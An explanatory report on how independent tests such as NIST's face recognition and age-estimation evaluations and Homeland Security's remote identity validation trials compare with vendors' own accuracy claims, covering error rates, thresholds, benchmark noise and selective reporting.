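# How often independent testing overturns developers' own claims about AI performance

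## What it means for a test to overturn a claim

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually publish figures for how well those systems work. A face recognition company may advertise an error rate, and a maker of hospital software may state how well its product predicts an illness. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Figures that a developer or seller produces and publishes itself are called self-reported results, and buyers and regulators often have no other evidence of how well a system works.

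A test is independent if the developer does not control its data, procedure or publication. An outside laboratory is only partly independent if it tests a product on the developer's data or needs the developer's consent to publish, because the developer can supply easy data or keep a bad result private.

When an independent test gives a different figure from the developer's, the cause may be the product, either of the tests, or the wording of the claim.

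### What a claim has to state

"Our system is 99% accurate" leaves too much open for anyone to check. A tester needs to know:

- the version of the system, since developers update products without renaming them;
- the task, for example comparing two photographs or searching a database for one face;
- the data, meaning whose faces, which hospitals or what questions;
- the metric, which is the quantity that the figure measures;
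- the threshold, which is the score above which the system declares a match or raises an alert;
- for a language model, the harness: the software, tools, prompts and computing budget wrapped around the model during the test.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, similarly tells outside testers to record the model version, the company serving the model, the prompts, the settings and the scoring method (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) catalogued public benchmark results and found that they rarely come with all of this information.

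### Error rates and thresholds

Face and fingerprint systems show most clearly why the threshold matters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, explains how they work in *A Tale of Two Errors*. The software turns each image into a mathematical template, compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system reports a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

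In an invented example, a face reader at an office door makes 10,000 comparisons, 9,000 with staff and 1,000 with strangers using a staff member's card. The owner can set the match threshold low or high.

| Threshold | Staff rejected | False non-match rate | Strangers admitted | False match rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 9,000 | 0.1% | 90 of 1,000 | 9% | 99% |
| High | 99 of 9,000 | 1.1% | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% |

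Both settings produce 100 errors in 10,000 comparisons, so the seller can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for either, but the low setting admits 90 times as many strangers. Accuracy also depends on the mix of people. If 9,000 of the comparisons had involved strangers and 1,000 staff, accuracy at the low setting would have been about 92%, with the same software and the same two error rates. On the original mix, a door that opened for everybody would have been 90% accurate. For reasons like these, NIST's *IREX 10*, a page on its iris recognition tests, warns that "no single numerical value" can fully describe a biometric system's accuracy. NIST instead holds the rate of one type of error fixed and compares products on the rate of the other.

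Searching a database adds another complication because every stored face is another chance of a mistake. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard model, in which this rate is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N for a false match rate FMR and a database of N people. By this formula, a system that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000 would return a false match in about 10% of such searches against 10,000 people and about 63% against 100,000. Most search algorithms behave this way, although NIST notes that a significant minority adjust their scores to keep the rate roughly constant as the database grows.

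Medical prediction models are usually reported with a different metric, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case, such as a patient who goes on to fall ill, above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, it covers all thresholds at once and does not show how the model performs at the one a hospital will use. It also doesn't measure calibration, meaning whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes calibration as crucial because poor calibration leads doctors to treat too many patients or too few. For example, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) applied a model that predicts death within 30 days of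 a heart attack to 38,642 patients whose records had not been used to build it. The AUC was a respectable 0.81, but the model overestimated the risk for patients to whom it assigned more than a 20% chance of dying.

### Four verdicts

Four verdicts cover the possible outcomes of a check.

- Confirmed: the independent result agrees with the claim within measurement error, under conditions that the claim stated and that match ordinary use. A result better than the claim counts as agreement.
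- Narrowed: the claim holds only under conditions that it did not state or that differ from ordinary use. A detector of AI-written text that reaches its advertised accuracy on long essays and misses it on short ones belongs here, if the advertisement did not mention length.
- Overturned: the claim fails under the conditions it was made for. If the developer named no conditions, ordinary use of the product as sold takes their place.
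- Untestable: outsiders lack the access or information needed to check the claim. The developer may refuse access to the system, or may not disclose the threshold or what it counted as a correct answer.

The hard cases are claims that could count as either narrowed or overturned. A claim is narrowed if an outsider has found conditions within its scope under which the figure holds. It is overturned if the developer expressly promised the performance in the setting where the system fell short, or if the system fell short in ordinary use and no outsider has reproduced the figure anywhere. Verdicts can also change. For example, an untestable claim may become testable when somebody obtains a test report from a public body through a freedom of information request.

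The gap between two separate scores usually counts as within measurement error if it is no more than 1.96 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a larger gap less than 5% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, a score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the gap between two scores has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

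Suppose a developer reports 90% on 500 questions and an outsider finds 87% on 500 others of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the three-point gap is only 1.5 times the standard error and does not overturn the claim. With 2,000 questions on each side, the same gap is three times the standard error and the claim is doubtful. A confirmation from a small test is therefore weak evidence. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of 198 science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% as the testers varied the prompt and settings, and that the differences were not statistically significant.

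The right margin also depends on what the developer claimed. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the developer and the tester used the same questions and the claim concerns only those, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so the formula above gives too wide a margin.

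### Where gaps come from

A test result can differ from a developer's claim by chance alone, and testers often underestimate how much. A language model's answers vary from run to run, and two tests of the same model can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two rival models, according to *evalci* (2026). Questions about the same passage of text add to the uncertainty, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. When a second language model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add further noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications. A tester who relies on standard errors that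 are too small will declare claims overturned too readily.

Different data can change a score just as much. Riley and colleagues distinguish a test on people similar to those in the development data, which checks whether the result is reproducible, from a test on a different population or setting, which checks whether the result still holds there. Performance often changes in the second kind of test. *Before Sepsis Strikes* reviews 45 studies of models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and related complications after abdominal surgery. One model's AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.782 on outside patients, and another's fell from 0.78 to 0.60. The AUC of a third, for liver transplants, rose from 0.731 to 0.755 on later patients. Only 15 of the 45 studies included a strict test, whether on later patients, at other hospitals or by independent investigators.

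A model that has seen the test questions during training may score higher than it would on new ones, whether or not its developer intended this. Testers can guard against this with a sequestered test set, which they keep hidden from developers.

The two sides may also define the outcome differently. If a developer counts a transfer to intensive care as deterioration and an outside hospital counts only deaths, the same alarm will have two different hit rates even if neither side has made a mistake.

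The harness is a large source of disagreement in tests of language models, above all when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, changing the harness alone moved scores by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, both released in 2025. Scores can vary even with an identical harness. In an experiment described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources. The most generous set-up scored 6 points above the strictest. Anthropic concluded that leads of less than 3 points on such tests deserve scepticism until the set-ups are documented and matched.

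Sometimes an outside tester has tested a different system under the same name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that companies hosting openly available models may compress them to save computing power or change the default settings, so the same name does not guarantee the same model. Unofficial resellers are a worse risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with the official services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A researcher who had used a reseller would have wrongly concluded that a sound claim was false.

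The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare early results with the developer's figures and investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible, but testers who look for faults only when their own score is lower than the developer's will tend to end up with results closer to the developer's figure.

Reporting only the best of several runs is harder to excuse. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 3 points above the model's true average. Counting several attempts as one has a bigger effect. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. A developer can honestly report either figure if it states the method. Developers can also take the majority answer from many attempts, which Epoch AI mentions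 as a possible way to inflate a score. Outside testers can make a related error as easily as developers, by adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions used for the final result.

Finally, a claim may be false because the company never ran the test, or ran it and published a different number. An independent test alone seldom proves this. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 model connections sold by the three resellers and found that 11 failed a test designed to identify the underlying model. They still wrote that such a mismatch does not establish what the operator intended. To show that a developer knew its figure was wrong, an investigator generally needs the developer's records.

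### Why there is no single failure rate

The share of claims that fail depends on which claims are counted. Suppose developers make 1,000 claims, and outsiders test 20 and overturn 10. Half of the tested claims have failed, but only 1% of all claims are known to have failed. If newspapers report nine of the tests, including eight that overturned a claim, the failure rate among the publicised tests is 89%. The true share among all 1,000 could be anything from 1% to 99%, because nobody has checked the other 980.

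The 50% is not a reliable estimate for the rest, because testers and journalists don't choose claims at random. They have limited time and tend to pick the ones that look suspicious. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims look doubtful and half of those are wrong, while 2% of the other 900 are wrong. Then 68 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, or 6.8%. Testers who pick their 20 from the doubtful group will still overturn 10 on average.

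Selection can also hide failures. A developer that suspects its product would do badly has a reason to refuse access, and its claim is then classed as untestable and left out of the count. Other samples lean towards prominent products. Epoch AI, for example, describes the models in its comparison of self-reported and independent scores as a curated subset of those released. The untested share is also large, at least for language models. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results for each pairing. To estimate a failure rate for claims in general, testers would have to draw claims at random, or test every product in a category, and publish the number of developers that refused.

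## The US standards institute's face recognition tests

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers anywhere can enter free of charge. They submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on a very large set of government photographs that the developers never see. NIST then publishes the error rates online under the developers' names.

NIST originally ran its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) every two to four years. Companies asked for more frequent tests as the technology improved, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). In 2017 NIST began continuous testing of one-to-one algorithms, which compare two photographs to check whether they show the same person, and developers could submit these at any time. In June 2019 it extended continuous testing to one-to-many algorithms, which search a database for a face. NIST later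 split FRVT into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers other tasks such as estimating a person's age.

### How a test works

NIST kept its procedures when it renamed its tests, according to its programme page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated). A test has six steps.

1. The developer signs an agreement. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which governs one-to-many entries, rules out anonymous participation and commits NIST to publishing all the results it obtains, with the developer's name.
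2. The developer fits the software to a standard programming interface and compiles it. NIST can run the compiled software but doesn't examine how it works.
3. The developer runs the software on a small set of validation images, encrypts everything and sends it to NIST. NIST repeats the run to check that its computers produce identical output.
4. NIST times the software and stops the test if it is too slow.
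5. NIST runs the software on the hidden photographs and calculates the error rates.
6. NIST publishes the results and updates the comparison whenever another algorithm completes the test.

In a one-to-one test, NIST first finds the threshold that gives the software a chosen false match rate, often one in a million. It then measures the false non-match rate at that threshold, so developers can't improve their results by picking a favorable threshold.

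NIST reports one-to-many results in two forms, which its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) links to different uses. For police investigations, where a person reviews the most similar faces, NIST applies no threshold and checks only how high the right face ranks. For automated uses such as aircraft boarding, the right face must also score above a threshold strict enough to make false alarms rare. An algorithm will miss more people under the stricter rule, so an advertised search accuracy means little unless the vendor says which rule applies.

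### Why the photographs stay hidden

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that NIST provides neither training images nor samples from the test, to keep developers from training their software on the test photographs. The validation images do not necessarily resemble those in the test, and the software must not adapt to any photograph it processes.

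NIST also forbids the software to contact a server. With an internet connection, it could send the photographs to its developer or fetch answers from a more powerful system. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all of the developer's tests and deletes its reports.

Even so, a developer can learn something about hidden data from its scores. Suppose it submitted 50 equally good versions of an algorithm, and their measured error rates differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The best of the 50 would look about 0.22 points better than it was. With three versions, the best would look about 0.08 points better. NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four months, or about three a year, and Grother and colleagues say this is partly to limit this kind of tuning.

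Developers can still prepare for the type of photograph used in the tests. Visa pictures follow a published standard, and NIST refers developers to a public collection of mugshots. This is legitimate, but a good result shows accuracy only on photographs of that type. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* found that 233 of the 503 algorithms in NIST's results were more than 99% accurate when comparing a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph. None reached 99% when comparing an unposed photograph with one from a kiosk.

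### Results from 2018 to 2026

Face recognition algorithms have improved greatly in NIST's tests. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, testimony to Congress in January 2020, NIST laboratory director Romine described a 2018 round that tested 127 algorithms on 26 million mugshots of 12 million people. The best algorithms failed in about 0.25% of searches, mostly because the person was injured or the earlier photograph was old. Romine attributed the gains since 2013 to deep neural networks, which had replaced or supplemented older methods.

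By July 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database returned a false match. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) listed it among the top performers. Romine did not give a false positive rate for the 2018 figure, so the difference between 0.25% and 0.15% does not reliably measure progress.

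The one-to-one results for March 2026 show how far the rest of the field trails the leaders. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that NIST had results for more than 350 algorithms. The first entry from Iris ID, a company better known for iris scanners, did best on photographs taken at borders, where it ranked 112th. With the threshold set to accept one in a million pairs of photos showing different people, it rejected 1.08% of pairs showing the same person.

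*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that, in the August 2026 results for one-to-many searches, differences in accuracy among the top performers were small and shrinking. The rankings also change quickly. In September, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose to the upper ranks in its first one-to-many test, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026).

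In October 2026 NIST set a new minimum one-to-one accuracy for developers new to the one-to-many test, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). A similar requirement already existed in 2019. Such a requirement saves NIST from running long searches with weak software, but it also keeps some of the worst products out of the one-to-many table, so an average from that table would make the industry look better than it is.

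### Differences between groups of people

An overall error rate can hide large differences between demographic groups. In December 2019 NIST published a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Romine told Congress that false match rates in one-to-one tests often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

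Most algorithms wrongly matched women more often than men, and children and elderly people more often than middle-aged adults. They also produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matters, although NIST did not test this. In one-to-many searches, some of the most accurate algorithms had similar false positive rates across the groups compared.

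If error rates differ by a factor of 100 between groups, a system that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 in one group would wrongly match one in 1,000 in another, so a claim based on the first group would not hold for the second. The operator usually can't correct this by adjusting the threshold, because a system normally applies the same one to everybody.

Later rounds show that demographic gaps in false positives persist in some algorithms and are much smaller in others. NIST's 2025 explanation of its results describes a one-to-many test with eight groups, defined by sex and by region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. One algorithm's false positive identification rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

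Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If false matches occurred only within a person's own group and both groups had a similar number of photographs per person, this imbalance would explain a factor of about 3.4, leaving a roughly 60-fold difference. NIST warns that the rates do not carry over to other databases and recommends its one-to-one results for underlying false match rates. Those results still showed disparities in September 2026, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

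### What vendors can still choose

Because the test photographs are hidden, developers cannot fit their software to the test, but they can still choose whether to enter, which software to submit and which results to advertise.

Developers can enter software that they don't sell. NIST's agreement requires only stable software that meets the test's specifications, and NIST (2020) describes the entries as prototypes from research laboratories. A company could enter a slow, expensive algorithm and sell a faster, less accurate one. Some of its customers may also still run an old version. In the 2020 results, one version of NEC's software missed about 20 times as many people as another.

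NIST's website adds to the risk of confusion because its default table of one-to-many results shows only each developer's most accurate algorithm. Buyers can protect themselves by asking which product contains the algorithm NIST tested. Some vendors volunteer this information. Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reports that Rank One, an American company now called ROC, said its entry in one round was the algorithm in version 1.22 of its development kit.

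Vendors can also choose not to enter the tests. Rank One said in the same announcement that several prominent vendors had not entered the one-to-one test for three years or more, and that customers should avoid them. Rank One competes with those vendors and had an obvious interest in saying so. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) described the participants in its one-to-many test as a substantial majority of the industry, which still left some developers out.

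A company may have an innocent reason for staying out of NIST's tests. The software has to run on NIST's own computers without a network connection, so a company that sells face recognition only as an online service would first have to repackage it. But a company that expects a poor result can also stay out, or withdraw before NIST receives its software, and the published report will not mention it. Once NIST has the software, the developer can no longer wait for its score before deciding whether to publish, although NIST may publish nothing about software that crashes or runs too slowly. If a vendor avoids the test and lets no other outsider examine its software, nobody outside the company can test its accuracy claims.

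Finally, vendors can advertise their best categories. NIST publishes separate results for mugshots, visa photographs, border photographs, side views and other conditions, and small differences can change the order. Suppose ten vendors were equally good and chance decided the winner in each of eight unrelated categories. Each vendor would have a 57% chance of coming first in at least one. Real categories overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but a first place is still weak evidence that a product is better than its close rivals.

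IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large French vendor, announced in August that it had come first in "most of the tested scenarios" of the one-to-many test, including searches of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on one visa and border test by more than 40% since 2025. The announcement contains no error rates, so a 40% cut could mean a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%, a difference that would matter to an airport.

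ROC (2025) made the narrower claim that its algorithm was the leading American-made one. In March 2026 its newer algorithm ranked fourth worldwide on mugshots, fifth on border photographs and 14th on photographs of people with their heads turned at least 45 degrees. Readers can check these rankings against NIST's tables, an advantage over most self-reported results. But they have to look up the error rates for their own kind of photograph, because a press release may not give them.

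### Installed products

NIST tests only recognition software, using existing photographs. A face reader at an entrance also has a camera and a program that selects the video frame, and the installer chooses the reader's position and match threshold. Strong sunlight behind a visitor can spoil the image before the recognition software receives it. Homeland Security's tests with live volunteers, covered in the next section, include some of these other factors.

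IPVM, a security equipment trade publication, tested and ranked installed face recognition products in 2023 and found gaps between their performance and the vendors' claims. Such tests can reveal faults that NIST's cannot, including poor cameras and badly chosen default settings. But they are much smaller, so they are poorly suited to measuring very rare errors. A test with 1,000 pairs of strangers can hardly distinguish a false match rate of one in 100,000 from one in a million.

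An installed product can test badly even if the software inside it has a good NIST score, and both results can be correct. But the bad result counts against a vendor that uses the NIST score to advertise the whole product.

### Age estimation: Yoti's figures and NIST's

A vendor's own figures can be compared more closely with NIST's for age estimation, which websites and shops use to keep children away from pornography, gambling or alcohol. The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimate is wrong in either direction. In 2014, the best algorithm NIST tested had an error of 4.3 years. Six developers took part in the first round of the current test, in 2024. For ages 13 to 16, their errors ranged from about 2.5 years for the British company Yoti to 5.2 years for Neurotechnology, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates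 with high marks from NIST, ACCS*.

Yoti (2025) compares its own results with outside ones in a white paper. For 18-year-olds, Yoti measured an average error of 1.2 years with its September 2024 model, while NIST measured 2.63 years with the same model, more than twice as much. Yoti tests on about 120,000 images of people aged 6 to 70, or roughly 1,800 for each year of age if spread evenly, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

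Yoti attributes the discrepancy to differences in the photographs. It trained its model mainly on selfies taken with phones and laptops, while NIST used visa photographs taken at US consular offices in Mexico. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, tested the model on images from a mobile device and found an error of 1.1 years, slightly better than Yoti's own figure. This result supports Yoti's explanation, but it is weaker evidence than a NIST result because vendors usually commission and pay for certification.

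The white paper also compares Yoti's own figures with NIST's results for an earlier model, which Yoti submitted in September 2023. NIST tested that model on small application photographs and larger mugshots.

| | NIST, application photographs | NIST, mugshots | Yoti's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 300 × 300 | 480 × 600 | 720 × 800 |
| Average error, ages 6–17 | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
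| Average error, ages 18–24 | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Average error, women 31–50 | 3.8 years | 3.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Average error, men 31–50 | 3.2 years | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Age threshold that 5% of 17-year-olds pass | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Age threshold that 1% of 17-year-olds pass | 32 | 28 | 23 |

For people under 25, these figures fit Yoti's explanation well. The error on mugshots is close to Yoti's own figure and much lower than the error on the smaller application photographs. The explanation fits less well for people aged 31 to 50. For them, the mugshots produced slightly bigger errors than the application photographs despite being larger images, and both errors were clearly worse than Yoti's figures, so something other than image size must be involved. The people in the photographs may differ, for example in nationality, and the table does not show whether Yoti's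 own figures come from the same version of the model.

The last two rows matter most to a business that has to keep out minors. If a website wants no more than 5% of 17-year-olds to get through, then according to Yoti's own test it can admit everyone whose estimated age is at least 20 and ask the rest for identification. With images like NIST's application photographs, it would have to raise that threshold to 28 and ask many more adults for identification.

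The figures also depend on the age group. Yoti advertises that its software correctly judges 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 21, so 0.7% pass as 21 or over. Seventeen-year-olds are harder to tell from adults than 13-year-olds are. Yoti's own thresholds in the table imply that between 1% and 5% of 17-year-olds would pass as 21 or over, and 10% did on NIST's mugshots.

Yoti also reports that only 0.1% of 13- to 17-year-olds pass at a threshold of 25. Many British shops use this threshold in a policy called Challenge 25, under which they ask anyone who looks younger than 25 to prove their age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate any developer had achieved in NIST's version of this test by May 2026 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. NIST's photographs are different and its mix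 of ages may be too, so this does not prove Yoti's figure wrong, but it does show that a shop should not expect 0.1% with every camera.

That record belonged to the German company Dermalog, but other companies lead on other measures. In the May results, an algorithm from Onfido, an Entrust brand, had the lowest rate of wrongly rejecting women. In February 2026, ROC had the lowest average error for South Asian women, 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the rankings also change with image resolution and the age threshold.

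Yoti's white paper also claims first place in NIST's test for average error at ages 13 to 16. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* confirms this, reporting the same rank and the same error, 1.88 years, for the October 2024 results. Yoti led that category again in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*.

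The outside evidence supports Yoti's accuracy figures only for good phone selfies, the usual input on websites. NIST found considerably larger errors on other photographs. In its white paper's summary, Yoti gives the figures without specifying a type of photograph, and it also offers the technology for uses beyond websites, at self-checkouts and in police work on images of child abuse.

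## Homeland Security's tests of remote identity checks

Many banks and government agencies let people prove who they are online by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. Software then checks that the document is genuine, that the selfie shows the person on it, and that the selfie was taken of a live face rather than a printout, screen or mask. The US Department of Homeland Security tests all three kinds of software at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that recruits paid volunteers. The department said it started the tests because there was "little independent or objective data" on how well and how fairly the products worked, Federal News Network reported.

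Buyers can seldom fill that gap themselves. According to SAIC (2026), the contractor whose scientists run the tests, organisations lack sequestered data that resemble real conditions, and large tests are expensive and need specialists.

The department has run two rounds of tests: the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) in 2023 and 2024, and the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025, with results in early 2026. Unlike NIST, the Maryland facility collects new images, using volunteers and ordinary phones.

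Even so, volunteers used a vendor's own capture process in only part of the rally. For face matching, vendors submitted packaged software, according to Biometric Update's *US selfie biometrics test RIVR running*. Passive spoof detectors, which analyze an ordinary selfie, also ran on images from an earlier session. Active spoof detectors control the capture and may prompt the user to blink or turn their head, so volunteers had to use them directly.

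### The 2023–24 demonstration

Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that nine of the 16 face-matching systems tested in RIVTD wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of genuine users, while the worst matched nobody. More than half of all errors occurred before any comparison, when the software could not extract a usable face from the picture of the document.

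In the spoof-detection track, the six active systems accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users. They failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people. One system let through 88% of attacks that used printouts or screens, but the median was 2%.

The department also tested 12 document checkers on 1,000 genuine identity cards and 1,000 fakes. It never published the detailed results, but it recommended that buyers choose systems with error rates below 10%.

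Homeland Security based its targets for the 2025 rally on what the industry had achieved in RIVTD, according to Passenger Terminal Today. Each measure has a goal and a less strict minimum standard, which the department calls a "threshold" although it is unrelated to a match threshold. A product that meets these targets performs well compared with its competitors but may not be safe enough for every use.

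### Matching selfies to documents

The first RIVR track used 1,632 volunteers, three phone models, and identity documents from more than one state. Paravision, a San Francisco face recognition company that took part, lists the targets in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*.

| Measure | Minimum standard | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selfies that the software fails to process | 5% | 1% |
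| Document images that the software fails to process | 5% | 1% |
| False non-match rate | 5% | 1% |
| False match rate | 0.05% | 0.01% |

For failures to process an image and for false non-matches, the facility reported each system's result on its worst combination of phone and state document, so good results on other phones could not offset a bad result on one.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met every minimum standard and five met every goal. Three systems wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users. The SAIC scientist who presented the results suggested that configuration or trouble processing the images might be the cause, so the matching software in these products may be good but badly set up, though customers would still have been locked out.

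The false match rates in the table come from random pairs of people. A fraudster with a choice of stolen documents would pick one that shows somebody similar, so the facility also compared people of similar age, sex and race. False matches were 11 times as common among these pairs on the median system. At that rate, a product advertised as making one false match in 10,000 comparisons would make about one in 900. Only three systems kept the rate for similar pairs below 0.01%, and of those only Paravision's also met all the other goals.

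Shufti, another vendor, met the ordinary goals. It advertised its "strong impostor resistance" to look-alikes based on 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts, but that rate of 0.02% is twice the goal.

### Detecting forged documents

Results were far worse in the second track, where seven systems had to tell genuine documents from forgeries supplied by the department's investigators. The minimum standard was an error rate below 10%, according to Microblink, one of the vendors. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four systems rejected too many genuine documents and five accepted too many fakes. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine document.

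Biometric Update concluded that none of the seven systems was robust, but its own figures show that one met the minimum standard on all three measures. Microblink has identified that system as its own. The system rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, accepted 0.88% of fakes and never failed to process a document. It missed only the stricter goal for genuine documents.

Accounts differ on which documents the facility used. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) refers to more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. RIVTD had found that accuracy varied with the issuing state, so how widely this result applies depends on which documents were used.

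### Detecting spoofs

For the third track, 645 volunteers made the genuine attempts using three phone models. Paravision (2026) describes three classes of attack. Class A consists of cheap methods such as printouts and screen replays, class B of masks and cut-out photographs, and class C of attacks that need special hardware or more money. The two main measures are the share of attacks a system accepts and the share of genuine users it rejects.

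Counts in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* suggest that active and passive systems tended to fail in opposite ways. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for genuine users, but only one, Paravision's, met it for attacks, so most passive vendors seem to have favoured convenience over security. Of the six active systems, three stopped enough attacks and only two accepted enough genuine users.

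Only two of the 18 systems met every minimum standard. Paravision's system accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected under 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. IDEMIA Public Security's active system accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took an average of 23 seconds per transaction.

A complete service has to combine all three checks, and their errors add up. A service that only just met the minimum standards would reject 5% of genuine users at the face match, 10% at the document check and 5% at the spoof check. If these errors were unrelated, it would turn away about 19% of genuine users overall. Measuring the combined rate directly requires putting people through the whole process, as *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) did with five commercial products on volunteers' own phones.

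Good light also flatters spoof detectors. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine passive systems on images of 634 volunteers from September 2024. The team came from SAIC and Homeland Security. The vendors had set their own software to reject 1% of genuine users, so the experiment compares each developer's intended error rate with the real one. It used three set-ups:

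- office light, with a member of staff guiding the volunteer;
- near darkness, again with guidance;
- good light, but with an app that took the picture automatically and no human help.

In office light, six of the nine systems rejected no more than about 1% of people on their worst phone. A seventh rejected 2%, but with roughly 300 volunteers the difference could be due to chance. The other two rejected 5% and 44%. In near darkness, eight of the nine rejected at least 5% on their worst phone. One of those eight, which had rejected nobody in office light, rejected 66% of people using an iPhone and 4% of those using a Samsung.

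The automatic app was closer to ordinary use, since people at home don't have a trained assistant. With it, only four systems stayed below the testers' limit of 3%, compared with seven in office light. Howard and colleagues estimated that the app doubled the odds of rejecting a genuine user and that low light quadrupled them. For most of these systems, the 1% setting held only in good light with a helper present and failed in conditions that customers often meet.

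### Certificates from a paid laboratory

Before RIVR, vendors of spoof detectors mostly cited certificates from iBeta, a commercial laboratory in Colorado. iBeta runs conformance tests, which pass or fail a product against a standard, usually at the vendor's request and expense. The standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, describes how to test spoof detection but sets no pass mark. iBeta chose its own pass marks and three levels of attack, according to a Paravision article comparing the two kinds of test. Paravision did well in RIVR and has an interest in promoting it, but it also holds an iBeta certificate.

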